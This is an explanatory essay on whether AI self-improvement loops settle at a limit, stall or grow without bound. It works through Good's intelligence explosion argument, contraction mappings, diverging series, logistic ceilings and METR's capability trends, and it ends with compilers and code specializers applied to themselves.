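# Do self-improvement loops in AI converge, stall or diverge?

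## What is a self-improvement loop, and how can it end?

A self-improvement loop is a process in which each round produces a better system, and that system affects how much the next round improves. A program that speeds up other programs forms such a loop when an engineer runs it on its own code. AI developers form one when they use an AI system to help build its replacement. The systems in a loop may settle at a limit, come to improve very slowly, or improve without bound, and researchers disagree about which to expect from AI.

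The best-known argument that such a loop would diverge comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine by 2000.

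Most of this is easy to accept, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose people build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, which builds a slightly better one, and so on for ever. The total improvement can still be very small if each gain is much smaller than the one before. Good's conclusion therefore depends on an unstated premise that the gains don't shrink too fast from one round to the next.

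In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers named a strong version of this premise the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers takes Good's argument seriously, but he calls this thesis its most crucial assumption and the most promising place to attack it. Perhaps a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above that of the people who started the process, too small a gain to call an explosion.

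The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made the second point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), noting that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without this improving the learning algorithms behind them. His example is now dated, since by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The worry about shrinking gains has held up better. It concerns what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in 2013 called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using the improvements it has already made.

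### Capability and the rule that changes it

To decide how fast is too fast, we need a number for how good an AI system is. We call this number the system's *capability*, written A. Researchers measure capability, for example, by the length of the tasks a system can finish or by an index that combines many test scores. In the examples below, A is an index without units.

The *update map* is the rule that turns this round's capability into the next round's. If the rule is "add 10", a system at 100 produces a successor at 110. A *fixed point* is a capability level that the update map leaves unchanged, so a system at that level can only build its equal. *Cycle time* is how long an improvement takes to increase research ability, and it determines when each round's change arrives. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls it the "generation time".

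### One start, several endings

Let capability start at 100, and let the first round add 10. Everything then depends on how each gain compares with the last.

If each gain is half the last, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, and capability rises to 110, 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every round closes half the remaining distance to 120, so capability gets arbitrarily close to 120 but never passes it. The update map is "halve the current capability and add 60". Applying it to 120 gives 120, so 120 is the fixed point.

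If each round still adds 10, capability grows linearly. It has no fixed point, because adding 10 always changes it. Capability reaches 1,000 after 90 rounds and 1,000,000 after 99,990 rounds.

If each gain is 1.5 times the last, capability rises to 110, 125 and 147.5 in the first three rounds and passes 1,000 in the tenth. Its percentage growth climbs from 10% a round and levels off towards 50%, which makes the growth exponential. The update map is "multiply by 1.5 and subtract 40", which also has a fixed point, at 80. But the loop starts above 80, and each round multiplies its distance from that point by 1.5. So a loop can have a fixed point and still not settle. The halving loop settles because its update map shrinks the distance to the fixed point, a condition that mathematicians have generalized in a theorem about "contractions".

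These examples let us define the three outcomes exactly. A loop *converges* if its capability approaches a finite limit. It *diverges* if its capability grows past every finite level, however slowly. It *stalls* if it slows until its gains are negligible. When capability never falls from one round to the next, a loop must either converge or diverge, and it can stall in either case.

Two computer scientists disagreed about that last point. Walsh used the halving pattern to argue that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still have bounded intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains need not have a bounded total. He cited the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows past every finite number. In the example, gains that followed this series would be 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, or ten divided by the number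 of the round.

| After round | Each gain half the last | Gain is 10 ÷ round number | Gain always 10 | Each gain 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 122.8 | 150 | 232 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 129.3 | 200 | 1,233 |
| 20 | 120.00 | 136.0 | 300 | 66,585 |

The harmonic loop passes 120 in its fourth round and has no limit, but it takes 12,367 rounds to reach 200 and about 7 × 10^38 to reach 1,000. Yampolskiy is mathematically right that diminishing returns do not prove that a limit exists. But a loop this slow would not support Good's argument, because it stalls in practice even though it diverges mathematically. Trends read from a short record can also mislead, since the halving and harmonic loops are identical for the first two rounds.

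A loop that converges can still improve a great deal. A loop with a limit of 120 and a loop with a limit of a billion both converge, but only the second would fit what Good predicted. Ord points out that a process can look exponential for a long time and turn out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens at a finite height that could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Chalmers similarly argues that physics surely limits any real machine, but that the limit is probably well beyond the human brain.

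### The measure and the calendar

How fast a loop seems to grow depends on the scale researchers choose. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step stands for multiplication by the same factor. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore accepts only measures that fit our ordinary sense of what "far more intelligent" means. Taking logarithms cannot turn a divergent loop into a convergent one, but using a test score capped at 100% can, because no system can exceed the maximum however good it becomes.

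Some of the evidence against the proportionality thesis has this problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, roughly a 33-million-fold increase, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is decent evidence that more hardware does not bring proportionate gains in performance. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people, not the chess programs, designed the next chips. Chess ratings are also logarithmic, so each equal rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor.

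The length of each round matters as much as the scale. Suppose the loop that gains 10 every round takes a year for its first round and twice as long for each round after that. The tenth round then ends after 1,023 years. Capability still grows past every finite level, but anyone living through it would call it a stall. If rounds instead get shorter fast enough, infinitely many fit into a finite period, which gives what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

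### Three claims under one name

Writers on AI often call all of this "recursive self-improvement", but they use the phrase for at least three claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI can do all of that research, and that AI progress accelerates by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops the phrase as a technical term and defines narrower ones.

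| Claim | Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with AI research | Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow |
| AI can do all of the research | R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Progress accelerates by itself | Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute |
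| Capability becomes infinite | Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Having a feedback loop is a weak condition, and the loop that stops at 120 meets it. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and that AI has had them for a long time.

Automatability is far more demanding, but reaching it doesn't settle the outcome either. It differs from automation, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in the job after machines can do it. Even if AI systems took over every research task, new ideas could become harder to find faster than the systems got better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration. In their models, an explosion may not follow, either because returns diminish or because a scarce input limits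 the loop.

Growth is self-sustaining acceleration if its percentage rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. Steady exponential growth does not meet this test, and neither does progress that speeds up only because companies hire more staff and buy more chips each year. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) draws much the same distinction using computer memory: a system that acquires more memory performs better without becoming better at improving itself, whereas a system that engineers a faster kind of memory may do both. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation. People could still do some of the research, provided their part did not become the bottleneck. The acceleration can also be temporary. The loop whose gains grow by half each round accelerates in this sense at first,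 but the effect fades as its growth rate nears 50%.

The table's definition of "intelligence explosion" is much stricter than Good's. Good required only that machines become far more intelligent than people, which a large finite gain would achieve. Chalmers likewise uses "singularity" for Good's mechanism whether or not anything goes to infinity.

Writers elsewhere use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research at Anthropic. A month later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". The two accounts don't contradict each other, because the first describes AI-assisted research and the second describes full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive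 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs' productivity compounds.

Other definitions specify how the loop must turn out. Yampolskiy's 2015 definition requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and that, in theory, escapes diminishing returns, so a loop that fizzles would not count. Ord, by contrast, includes loops in which people do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly die out. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the definitions table list prominent people in AI who use the phrase for any feedback, and others who reserve it for super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising without limit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers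 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different ambitions.

These differences matter for interpreting forecasts. Axios reported that in May 2026 Clark put the odds above 60% that some AI model will have trained its own successor from start to finish before 2029. This forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if each gain in the loop were half the size of the last.

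## When does repeated improvement settle at a limit?

The halving loop, which starts at 100 and settles at 120, is a simple case of a theorem that Stefan Banach proved in 1922. The theorem covers any repeated step that keeps bringing points closer together, and it bounds the distance to the limit. Many loops settle without meeting Banach's condition, and some loops with shrinking gains never settle.

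### Banach's contraction theorem

Write T for the update map, so that a system of capability x builds a successor of capability T(x). The map is a *contraction* if there is some number q, at least 0 but less than 1, such that for every pair of capabilities x and y

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ q |x − y|.

If two systems each build a successor, the gap between the successors is at most q times the gap between the originals. Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the map repeatedly leads to that point from any start. The theorem applies to single numbers, lists of numbers and functions. It requires only a way to measure distance and a space that is *complete*, which roughly means that it has no holes where a limit should be.

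The proof uses little more than a geometric series, as *A unified theory of cone metric spaces* (2011) shows in a more general setting. Suppose the first round changes capability by an amount d. The second round applies T to both ends of that step, so it changes capability by at most qd, and the third by at most q²d. After n rounds, all the changes still to come add up to at most

qⁿd + qⁿ⁺¹d + qⁿ⁺²d + … = qⁿd / (1 − q).

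This total shrinks towards zero as n grows, so capability must converge to some limit x*. Another round would leave x* unchanged, so x* is a fixed point. There cannot be a second fixed point, because T would leave the distance between the two unchanged, but a contraction must shrink it.

The same sum gives the error bound. If x₀ is the starting level and xₙ the level after n rounds, then

|xₙ − x*| ≤ qⁿ/(1 − q) × |x₁ − x₀|.

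In the halving loop, T(x) = 0.5x + 60 and the starting level is 100. The map halves the gap between any two levels, so q is 0.5, and the first step is 10. The bound on the distance to the limit is 20 before the first round, 10 after it and 0.02 after ten rounds. The bound is exact here because every step is in the same direction and exactly half the size of the last.

Starting at 500 instead gives 310, 215, 167.5 and so on, toward the same limit of 120. A contraction is therefore an odd assumption about self-improvement, because a system that starts above the limit gets worse as it approaches it. And if two developers' loops follow the same map, any lead one has over the other shrinks toward zero.

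The limit can also be far away. Total improvement is at most 1/(1 − q) times the first gain, which is twice the first gain when q is 0.5 and a hundred times when q is 0.99. The factor q also has to stay below 1 by a fixed margin. For example, the map T(x) = x + 1/x brings any two levels above 1 closer together, but no single q below 1 works for every pair, and the map has no fixed point. Starting from 100, capability takes about 15,000 rounds to reach 200, and it keeps rising without bound.

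### Two AI processes that settle

*Value iteration* provably converges in this way. It is an algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. The algorithm keeps a table with one number for each situation, or state, the program could be in. Each number estimates the total future reward from that state, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In each sweep, the algorithm calculates a total for every action in every state by adding the expected immediate reward to γ times the expected value of the next state. The highest total for each state becomes its new estimate.

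According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this operation is a contraction when there are finitely many states and we measure the distance between two tables by the largest difference between their corresponding entries. The factor q is γ. *CertRL* (2020) uses Banach's theorem to prove that value iteration and a related method converge, with proofs written for the proof checker Coq.

The simplest case has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each update multiplies the estimate by 0.9 and adds 1, so the fixed point is 10. Starting from zero, the estimates run 1, 1.9, 2.71, and they come within 1% of that limit after 44 sweeps. With γ at 0.99, the same accuracy takes 459 sweeps.

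Value iteration improves a table of values but not the procedure that updates it. The update rule, the model of the environment and γ stay as the programmer wrote them. A more accurate table doesn't make the next sweep more powerful, since with γ at 0.9 each sweep is only guaranteed to remove a tenth of the largest error, whatever its size. Value iteration also converges to the solution of a problem that someone specified in advance. In Good's loop, by contrast, each machine designs the next one.

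Banach's theorem could still cover Good's loop, because T can include every effect that better designers have on later gains. The theorem requires T to be a contraction, which the programmer ensures in value iteration by choosing γ below 1. But nobody could check whether Good's loop meets this condition without knowing how well machines design at capability levels that no machine has reached.

Even within reinforcement learning, convergence is guaranteed only under limited conditions. Value iteration needs a known model of the environment, but most practical methods learn from samples. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that these methods have no general convergence guarantee once the problem is too large to represent in a table, and that they can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

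Language models that revise their own text also settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, using the same prompt every time. With randomness turned off, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. Such a version is a fixed point, like a compiler that reproduces itself exactly from its own source code. With default randomness, 94% of the abstracts still reached such a version, but small edits often continued afterwards. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged ten of the sequences produced without randomness and preferred the final version every time, so the text improved before it stopped changing.

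Wu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the sizes of the edits made with default randomness. Apart from a small floor, each edit was about 40% as large as the one before. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) explains this pattern as a contraction with added noise, but warns that one sequence of drafts cannot establish a contraction, because the definition compares different starting points. A contraction over all texts seems unlikely, because repeated editing would then turn two abstracts with the same title but different findings into the same abstract, even though the prompt includes an instruction to preserve findings. There are probably many fixed points, each attracting nearby drafts. GPT-5.5 never changes in this experiment, so the result is evidence about polishing a text, not about building a better model.

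### Stable levels and thresholds

When a map has several fixed points, its slope at each one determines whether nearby loops settle there. The slope is the change in the next round's capability per unit change in this round's. Close to a fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the fixed point is *stable*. If the slope is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows and the fixed point is *unstable*. If the slope is exactly 1 or −1, stability depends on how the map curves.

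The halving loop has a slope of 0.5 at its fixed point of 120. The loop whose gains grow by half each round has a slope of 1.5 at its fixed point of 80, so it moves away from that point. A negative slope makes a loop jump from one side of the fixed point to the other. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) works through the example of entering a number into a calculator set to radians and pressing the cosine key repeatedly. The display alternates above and below 0.739 as it settles there. The slope at that point is about −0.67, so each press removes about a third of the remaining error.

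A system's starting capability can determine where it settles. On a graph of the next round's capability against this round's, the fixed points are where the update map crosses the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The system improves where the map is above the diagonal and gets worse where it is below. For example, an S-shaped map might cross the diagonal at 50, 100 and 200. If it is shallow at the outer crossings and steep at the middle one, 50 and 200 are stable and 100 is an unstable threshold between them.

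One map with this shape is T(x) = x + (x − 50)(x − 100)(200 − x)/20,000. A system that starts at 105 gains only 1.3 in the first round but reaches 199 after fifteen. A system that starts at 95 loses 1.2 in the first round and falls to 54 after fifteen, so the gap between the two systems grows from 10 points to 145.

Economists use the same picture for poverty traps. *Growth, Poverty Trap and Escape* (2023) describes a model in which households that start with assets below a threshold become steadily poorer and those above it become richer, until each group reaches its own stable level. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested a similar threshold for machines that build machines. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he proposed that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", and that above it the process could become explosive. An AI system that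 introduces more faults than it repairs would be below such a threshold. But crossing a threshold does not by itself make growth explosive, since in the S-shaped map a system that gets past 100 still stops at 200.

### Improvement that never goes backwards

If a developer replaces the current system only when the new version is better, capability never falls. If capability also has an upper bound, it must converge to the lowest level it never exceeds, whether or not the map is a contraction. Capability must eventually come within any given distance of that level, since otherwise some lower level would also be a bound, and it then stays within that distance because it never falls.

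Unlike Banach's theorem, this argument gives no error bound and no way to find L, which may be far below the best attainable level. For example, every small change might make a system at level 130 worse, even though a quite different design would reach 1,000. A developer who rejects every setback will stay at 130. Yampolskiy raises this problem for any system that must never lose intelligence, even temporarily, on its way to a better design.

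The rule also depends on the *verifier*, which judges whether a candidate improvement is better. The verifier can be a test, a proof checker, a game result or another model. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one is better at chess and the other at poker. He adds that a self-improving system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, a problem he considered unsolved in 2015. If the verifier sometimes accepts a worse version, true capability can fall, and the proof of convergence no longer applies.

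### Shrinking gains, with and without a limit

If no upper bound is given, whether repeated improvement settles at a limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows past every number even though its terms shrink toward zero, because they can be split into groups that each add up to more than 1/2. The sum 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8. Doubling the length of the group each time gives infinitely many such groups.

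Squaring the denominators gives the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which converges. Every term 1/n² after the first is smaller than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n. Almost everything cancels when these differences are added, so their total stays below 1 and the whole series stays below 2. Its exact value is π²/6, or about 1.645. A loop that starts at 100 and gains 10/n² in round n therefore converges to about 116.4. It approaches that limit slowly, with nearly 1 point still to gain after ten rounds, compared with 0.02 for the halving loop.

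Only a small difference in how fast the gains shrink separates these cases. Ord points out that even gains of 1/(n log n), which are smaller than the harmonic ones, add up without bound. Gains of 1/n^1.01, however, have a finite total of about 100.6. After a million rounds, the harmonic gains add up to 14.4 and the gains with a limit to 13.5, so no realistic measurement of AI progress could distinguish such loops.

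A model can avoid this problem by assuming that gains never fall below some positive minimum, but that assumption already guarantees growth without limit. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) describes an AI agent that feeds its output back into its *context*, the text it works from. The main theorem is that the context grows without bound once it passes a certain threshold. The theorem assumes that every round above the threshold adds at least a fixed amount, so it diverges for the same reason as the loop that always gains 10. Ando acknowledges that divergence is no longer certain if the context responds less than proportionally to new information.

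Another problem with Ando's theory is that the quantity that diverges is context length, which does not measure capability. Ando tested the theory on a small language model, Llama-3-8B, over ten rounds. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens (words or parts of words) a round and reached 218. With sampling turned off, it levelled off at 9. On one of the proposed measures of information gain, every non-empty message scores at least 1, so an agent could meet the theory's condition by writing almost anything. A hard cap on context length also keeps the model's context bounded. Wu and colleagues saw their text settle partly because each revision replaced the previous one, whereas Ando's agent accumulates text.

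### Logistic growth and the hidden ceiling

Growth that begins fast and levels off often follows the *logistic equation*:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

The left side is the rate at which capability A changes over time, k sets the initial pace, and K is the ceiling. When A is small compared with K, the bracket is very close to 1, so the equation is approximately dA/dt = kA, which is exponential growth. When A is a tenth of K, growth is still 90% of the exponential rate. The curve is steepest when A is half of K, at its *inflection point*, and then flattens. Ord describes the logistic as exponential growth minus a second term, which represents an effect such as overcrowding that starts out tiny and eventually dominates.

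The early part of the curve therefore gives almost no information about K. The table shows three processes that start at 1 on an open-ended measure and have the same k.

| Time, in initial doubling periods | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.99 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 7 | 126 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 929 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 6,210 | 16,120 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 9,906 | 511,856 | 1,048,576 |

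After seven doublings, the two processes with ceilings differ by about 1%, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. Measurements of AI capability are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

A dispute over METR's measurements shows how much the answer can depend on the method. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that a fitted S-curve would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found an inflection point already in the past, on 6 June 2025.

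An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this fit implies that time horizons would never exceed about twice their mid-2025 level. That is a far stronger claim than saying growth must end some day, and the evidence for it is weak. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but it had an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same points they had used to fit it. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons dominated the result. They do not offer the curve as a forecast, and they accept that data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

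They explain the trend by modeling capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that taught models to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. More generally, they prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last one flattens. If AI progress works like this, it can continue after one method plateaus, but only if someone, or some AI system, finds the next method.

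### Overshoot, cycles and chaos

Logistic growth in continuous time never overshoots its ceiling, because growth slows smoothly as capability gets close. When improvement comes in rounds, each round uses the level at which it began, and a large step can go too far. The discrete version of the rule, known as the *logistic map*, is

next A = A + gA(1 − A/K),

where g is the proportional gain per round far below the ceiling, so that g = 0.5 means 50%. The slope of this map at K is 1 − g. By the local test, K is stable when g is between 0 and 2.

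In this example, the ceiling K is 1,000 and capability starts at 100. If g is 1 or less, capability climbs toward the ceiling without passing it. If g is 1.8, capability goes from 100 to 262, 610, 1,038, 967 and 1,025, swinging around 1,000 in ever smaller steps. If g is 2.3, it ends up alternating indefinitely between about 688 and 1,182. Raising g further produces cycles of four levels, then eight, then sixteen. From about 2.57, the map becomes chaotic for many values of g. Capability then follows no repeating pattern, and two systems that start almost alike soon follow unrelated paths.

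For AI, an overshoot would mean that a new version had become too large or complex to work well, so its successor came out worse. Lasting cycles require g above 2, which means that a system far below the ceiling more than triples its capability each round. A developer can also prevent cycles by keeping only the best version so far. With g at 2.3, capability goes from 100 to 307, 796 and then 1,169. The next version would drop to 714, so the developer rejects it and stays at 1,169. Capability then never falls, and because it has an upper bound, it must converge rather than cycle or become chaotic. This method requires a verifier that reliably detects the decline, an old version that is still available, and a standard of comparison that doesn't change between rounds.

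### What could set the ceiling?

Ord lists several limits that could stop AI improvement, some much higher than others. The table groups the main ones by what would have to change to raise them.

| Ceiling | What it limits | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Skills that the available data barely cover, such as those that depend on context or are hard to put into words | New observations and experiments |
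| Algorithms | What one kind of program, such as a neural network, can do with a given amount of computing power | A different kind of program |
| Hardware | How much computation one kind of chip can do with given resources | A different chip technology |
| Physics | How much computation any device can do with given matter and energy | More matter and energy, but no better design |

Physical limits are the most certain and probably the most distant. One is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Yampolskiy considers ultimate physical limits indisputable but thinks computers are probably very far from them. Ord adds that even a perfect silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and that a loop could stop below all of these limits because of a weakness in the AI system that started it.

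Some limits come from the task itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which computers have solved, so extra intelligence cannot improve on perfect play. There are also problems that no program can solve.

A ceiling also stops a loop only if the loop cannot raise it. Suppose better systems keep finding better algorithms and chips, so that the ceiling, K, is always ten times current capability. The bracket in the logistic equation then stays at 0.9, and growth continues exponentially at 90% of its original rate. New ideas may become harder to find as research advances, which can shrink the gains even without a fixed ceiling.

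Limits on how fast capability grows do not by themselves make it converge. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) translates a data centre's power, cooling and memory bandwidth into caps on the speed of growth. It then derives conditions under which these caps rule out runaway growth, defined as capability becoming infinite in finite time. A loop that adds 10 points every year has no runaway growth in this sense, but it still exceeds every level eventually. As Ord explains, a cap on absolute speed turns the curve into a straight line, while a cap on percentage growth turns it into an exponential.

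### Would every loop end in the same place?

In 2015 Yampolskiy proposed the "RSI Convergence Theory", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. It holds that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, however they began. Convergence in this theory means that many loops reach one design, whereas so far it has meant that one loop's capability approaches a limit.

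Yampolskiy argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They would then try to run faster by making their source code as short as possible, and so would all discover the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that would act optimally but that no computer can run exactly.

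He acknowledges that the systems might not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments. These exceptions are large, and the main argument has problems too.

Even if intelligence has an upper limit, some loops may never reach it. A loop that never goes backwards can still get stuck well below the best design, and in the S-shaped map, two systems with the same update rule end up at 50 and 200 from different starting points. All loops would reach the same design regardless of where they start only if something like Banach's condition held across the space of possible designs, and Yampolskiy gives no reason to think it does.

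It is also doubtful that faster programs will be shorter. Short programs are often slow, because a longer program can store results or handle special cases that a shorter one has to work out from scratch. AIXI is the extreme case, since its definition is short but it is impossible to run. Moreover, no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. This is a theorem, so greater intelligence would not change it, although a system might still find the shortest program in particular cases.

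Yampolskiy's theory also conflicts with his own definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires gains that keep getting larger. If capability has an upper limit and never falls, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. He describes the theory as an intuition from a thought experiment, and it should be treated as little more than that.

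## What happens when a compiler or code optimizer is applied to itself?

A *compiler* is a program that translates the source code people write into machine code that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler is also designed to make the machine code fast. Because a compiler is a program, programmers can run it on its own source code. They have done so since at least 1962, when Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp. This makes compilers one of the oldest self-improvement loops in software, but the gains usually stop after one round.

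### How a compiler builds itself

A compiler is *self-hosting* if its source code is in the language that it translates. One example is GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, which many programmers use for C and C++. Installing a new version from source requires an older compiler to start the process. As GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains, the default procedure then builds GCC three times:

1. The old compiler translates GCC's source code, which produces the stage 1 compiler.
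2. Stage 1 translates the same source code, which produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates the same source code again, which produces stage 3.

The build system then compares stages 2 and 3, which should be identical.

Stage 1 can apply all of GCC's new optimizations to the programs it compiles, but its own machine code lacks them because the old compiler produced it. Stage 2 is the first to benefit. Suppose that stage 1 takes 100 minutes to translate GCC, and that the new optimizations cut a program's running time by 20%. Stage 2 then takes 80 minutes. Stage 3 is the same program as stage 2, so it also takes 80 minutes, with no second 20% cut to 64.

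To see why, let S be the compiler's source code and f the translation that S describes. Stage 1 and stage 2 both carry out f. Stage 2 runs faster, but speed doesn't affect a compiler's output. Stage 1 turns S into f(S), which is stage 2. Stage 2 also turns S into f(S), so stage 3 is identical to stage 2. This is an extreme case of the contractions in the previous section, because the result is the same whichever old compiler we start with, as long as it translates S correctly.

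The comparison is useful for finding bugs, as OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC* points out. According to GCC's documentation, a difference between stages 2 and 3 normally means that stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug. But a match does not prove that the compiler is correct. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden back door that detects when it is compiling its own source code and adds the back door to the new copy, even though the source code contains no trace of it. The same source code can therefore lead to a clean fixed point or a corrupted one, depending on which compiler starts the loop.

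### How large is the gain?

Developers often get a further gain from *profile-guided optimization*. They first build a version of the compiler that counts how often each part of its code runs. They use that version to compile typical programs, often including the compiler itself, and then rebuild the compiler using the counts. The new build can, for example, place frequently used code close together.

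The LLVM project develops Clang, another widely used compiler, and the project's guide to this method relies on user reports. Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries* covers the project's switch to the method. The blogger peter0x44 combined the method with a higher optimization level and tuning for one processor, which took 72 minutes on a 16-core laptop. daily.dev's *Building a Host-Tuned GCC to Make GCC Compile Faster* summarizes the results. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate tool from Facebook that rearranges a program's machine code after compilation.

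| Compiler | Added optimization | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.3 | Profile guidance | About 7% faster on C programs | GCC |
| Clang | Profile guidance | Compile time down by 20% | LLVM |
| Clang for Windows | Profile guidance | Builds about 22% faster | Phoronix |
| GCC 16 | Profile guidance, processor tuning and a higher optimization level | Compile times 12–24% better than with a standard Linux build | daily.dev |
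| GCC 8.2 | BOLT, on top of profile guidance | 7.45% faster | Panchenko and colleagues |
| Clang | BOLT, on top of profile guidance and whole-program optimization | 15.0% faster | Panchenko and colleagues |

These gains are useful, but repeating the process should add little. The profile counts mostly reflect which steps the compiler takes on a given input, and a faster compiler takes the same steps. A new method invented by engineers can still improve a compiler that has already used its own optimizations. BOLT, for example, cut the number of jumps the processor made while running Clang by 44%, largely because it works directly on the machine code, where profile data is most accurate.

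New optimization methods have arrived slowly. In 1998 Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher at Microsoft, compared programs compiled with and without optimization and estimated that decades of compiler research had made code about 4% faster each year, which doubles its speed every 18 years. The estimate was rough and partly in jest, and compiler research has other aims besides speed. Still, it suggests that gains have been modest even with human programmers in the loop.

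### The generator that reproduces itself

The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura found a more surprising form of self-application in 1971. It uses a *specializer*, a program that takes another program and part of that program's input, and produces a simpler program that needs only the rest of the input. For example, a specializer given a program that raises x to the power n, and the value n = 3, can produce a program that just calculates x × x × x.

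A specializer becomes more powerful when combined with an *interpreter*, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it. An interpreter takes two inputs, the source code and the data. Futamura's three *projections* fix one input at a time:

| Program to specialize | Input to fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | One program's source code | A compiled version of that program |
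| Specializer | The interpreter | A compiler |
| Specializer | The specializer | A compiler generator, which turns any interpreter into a compiler |

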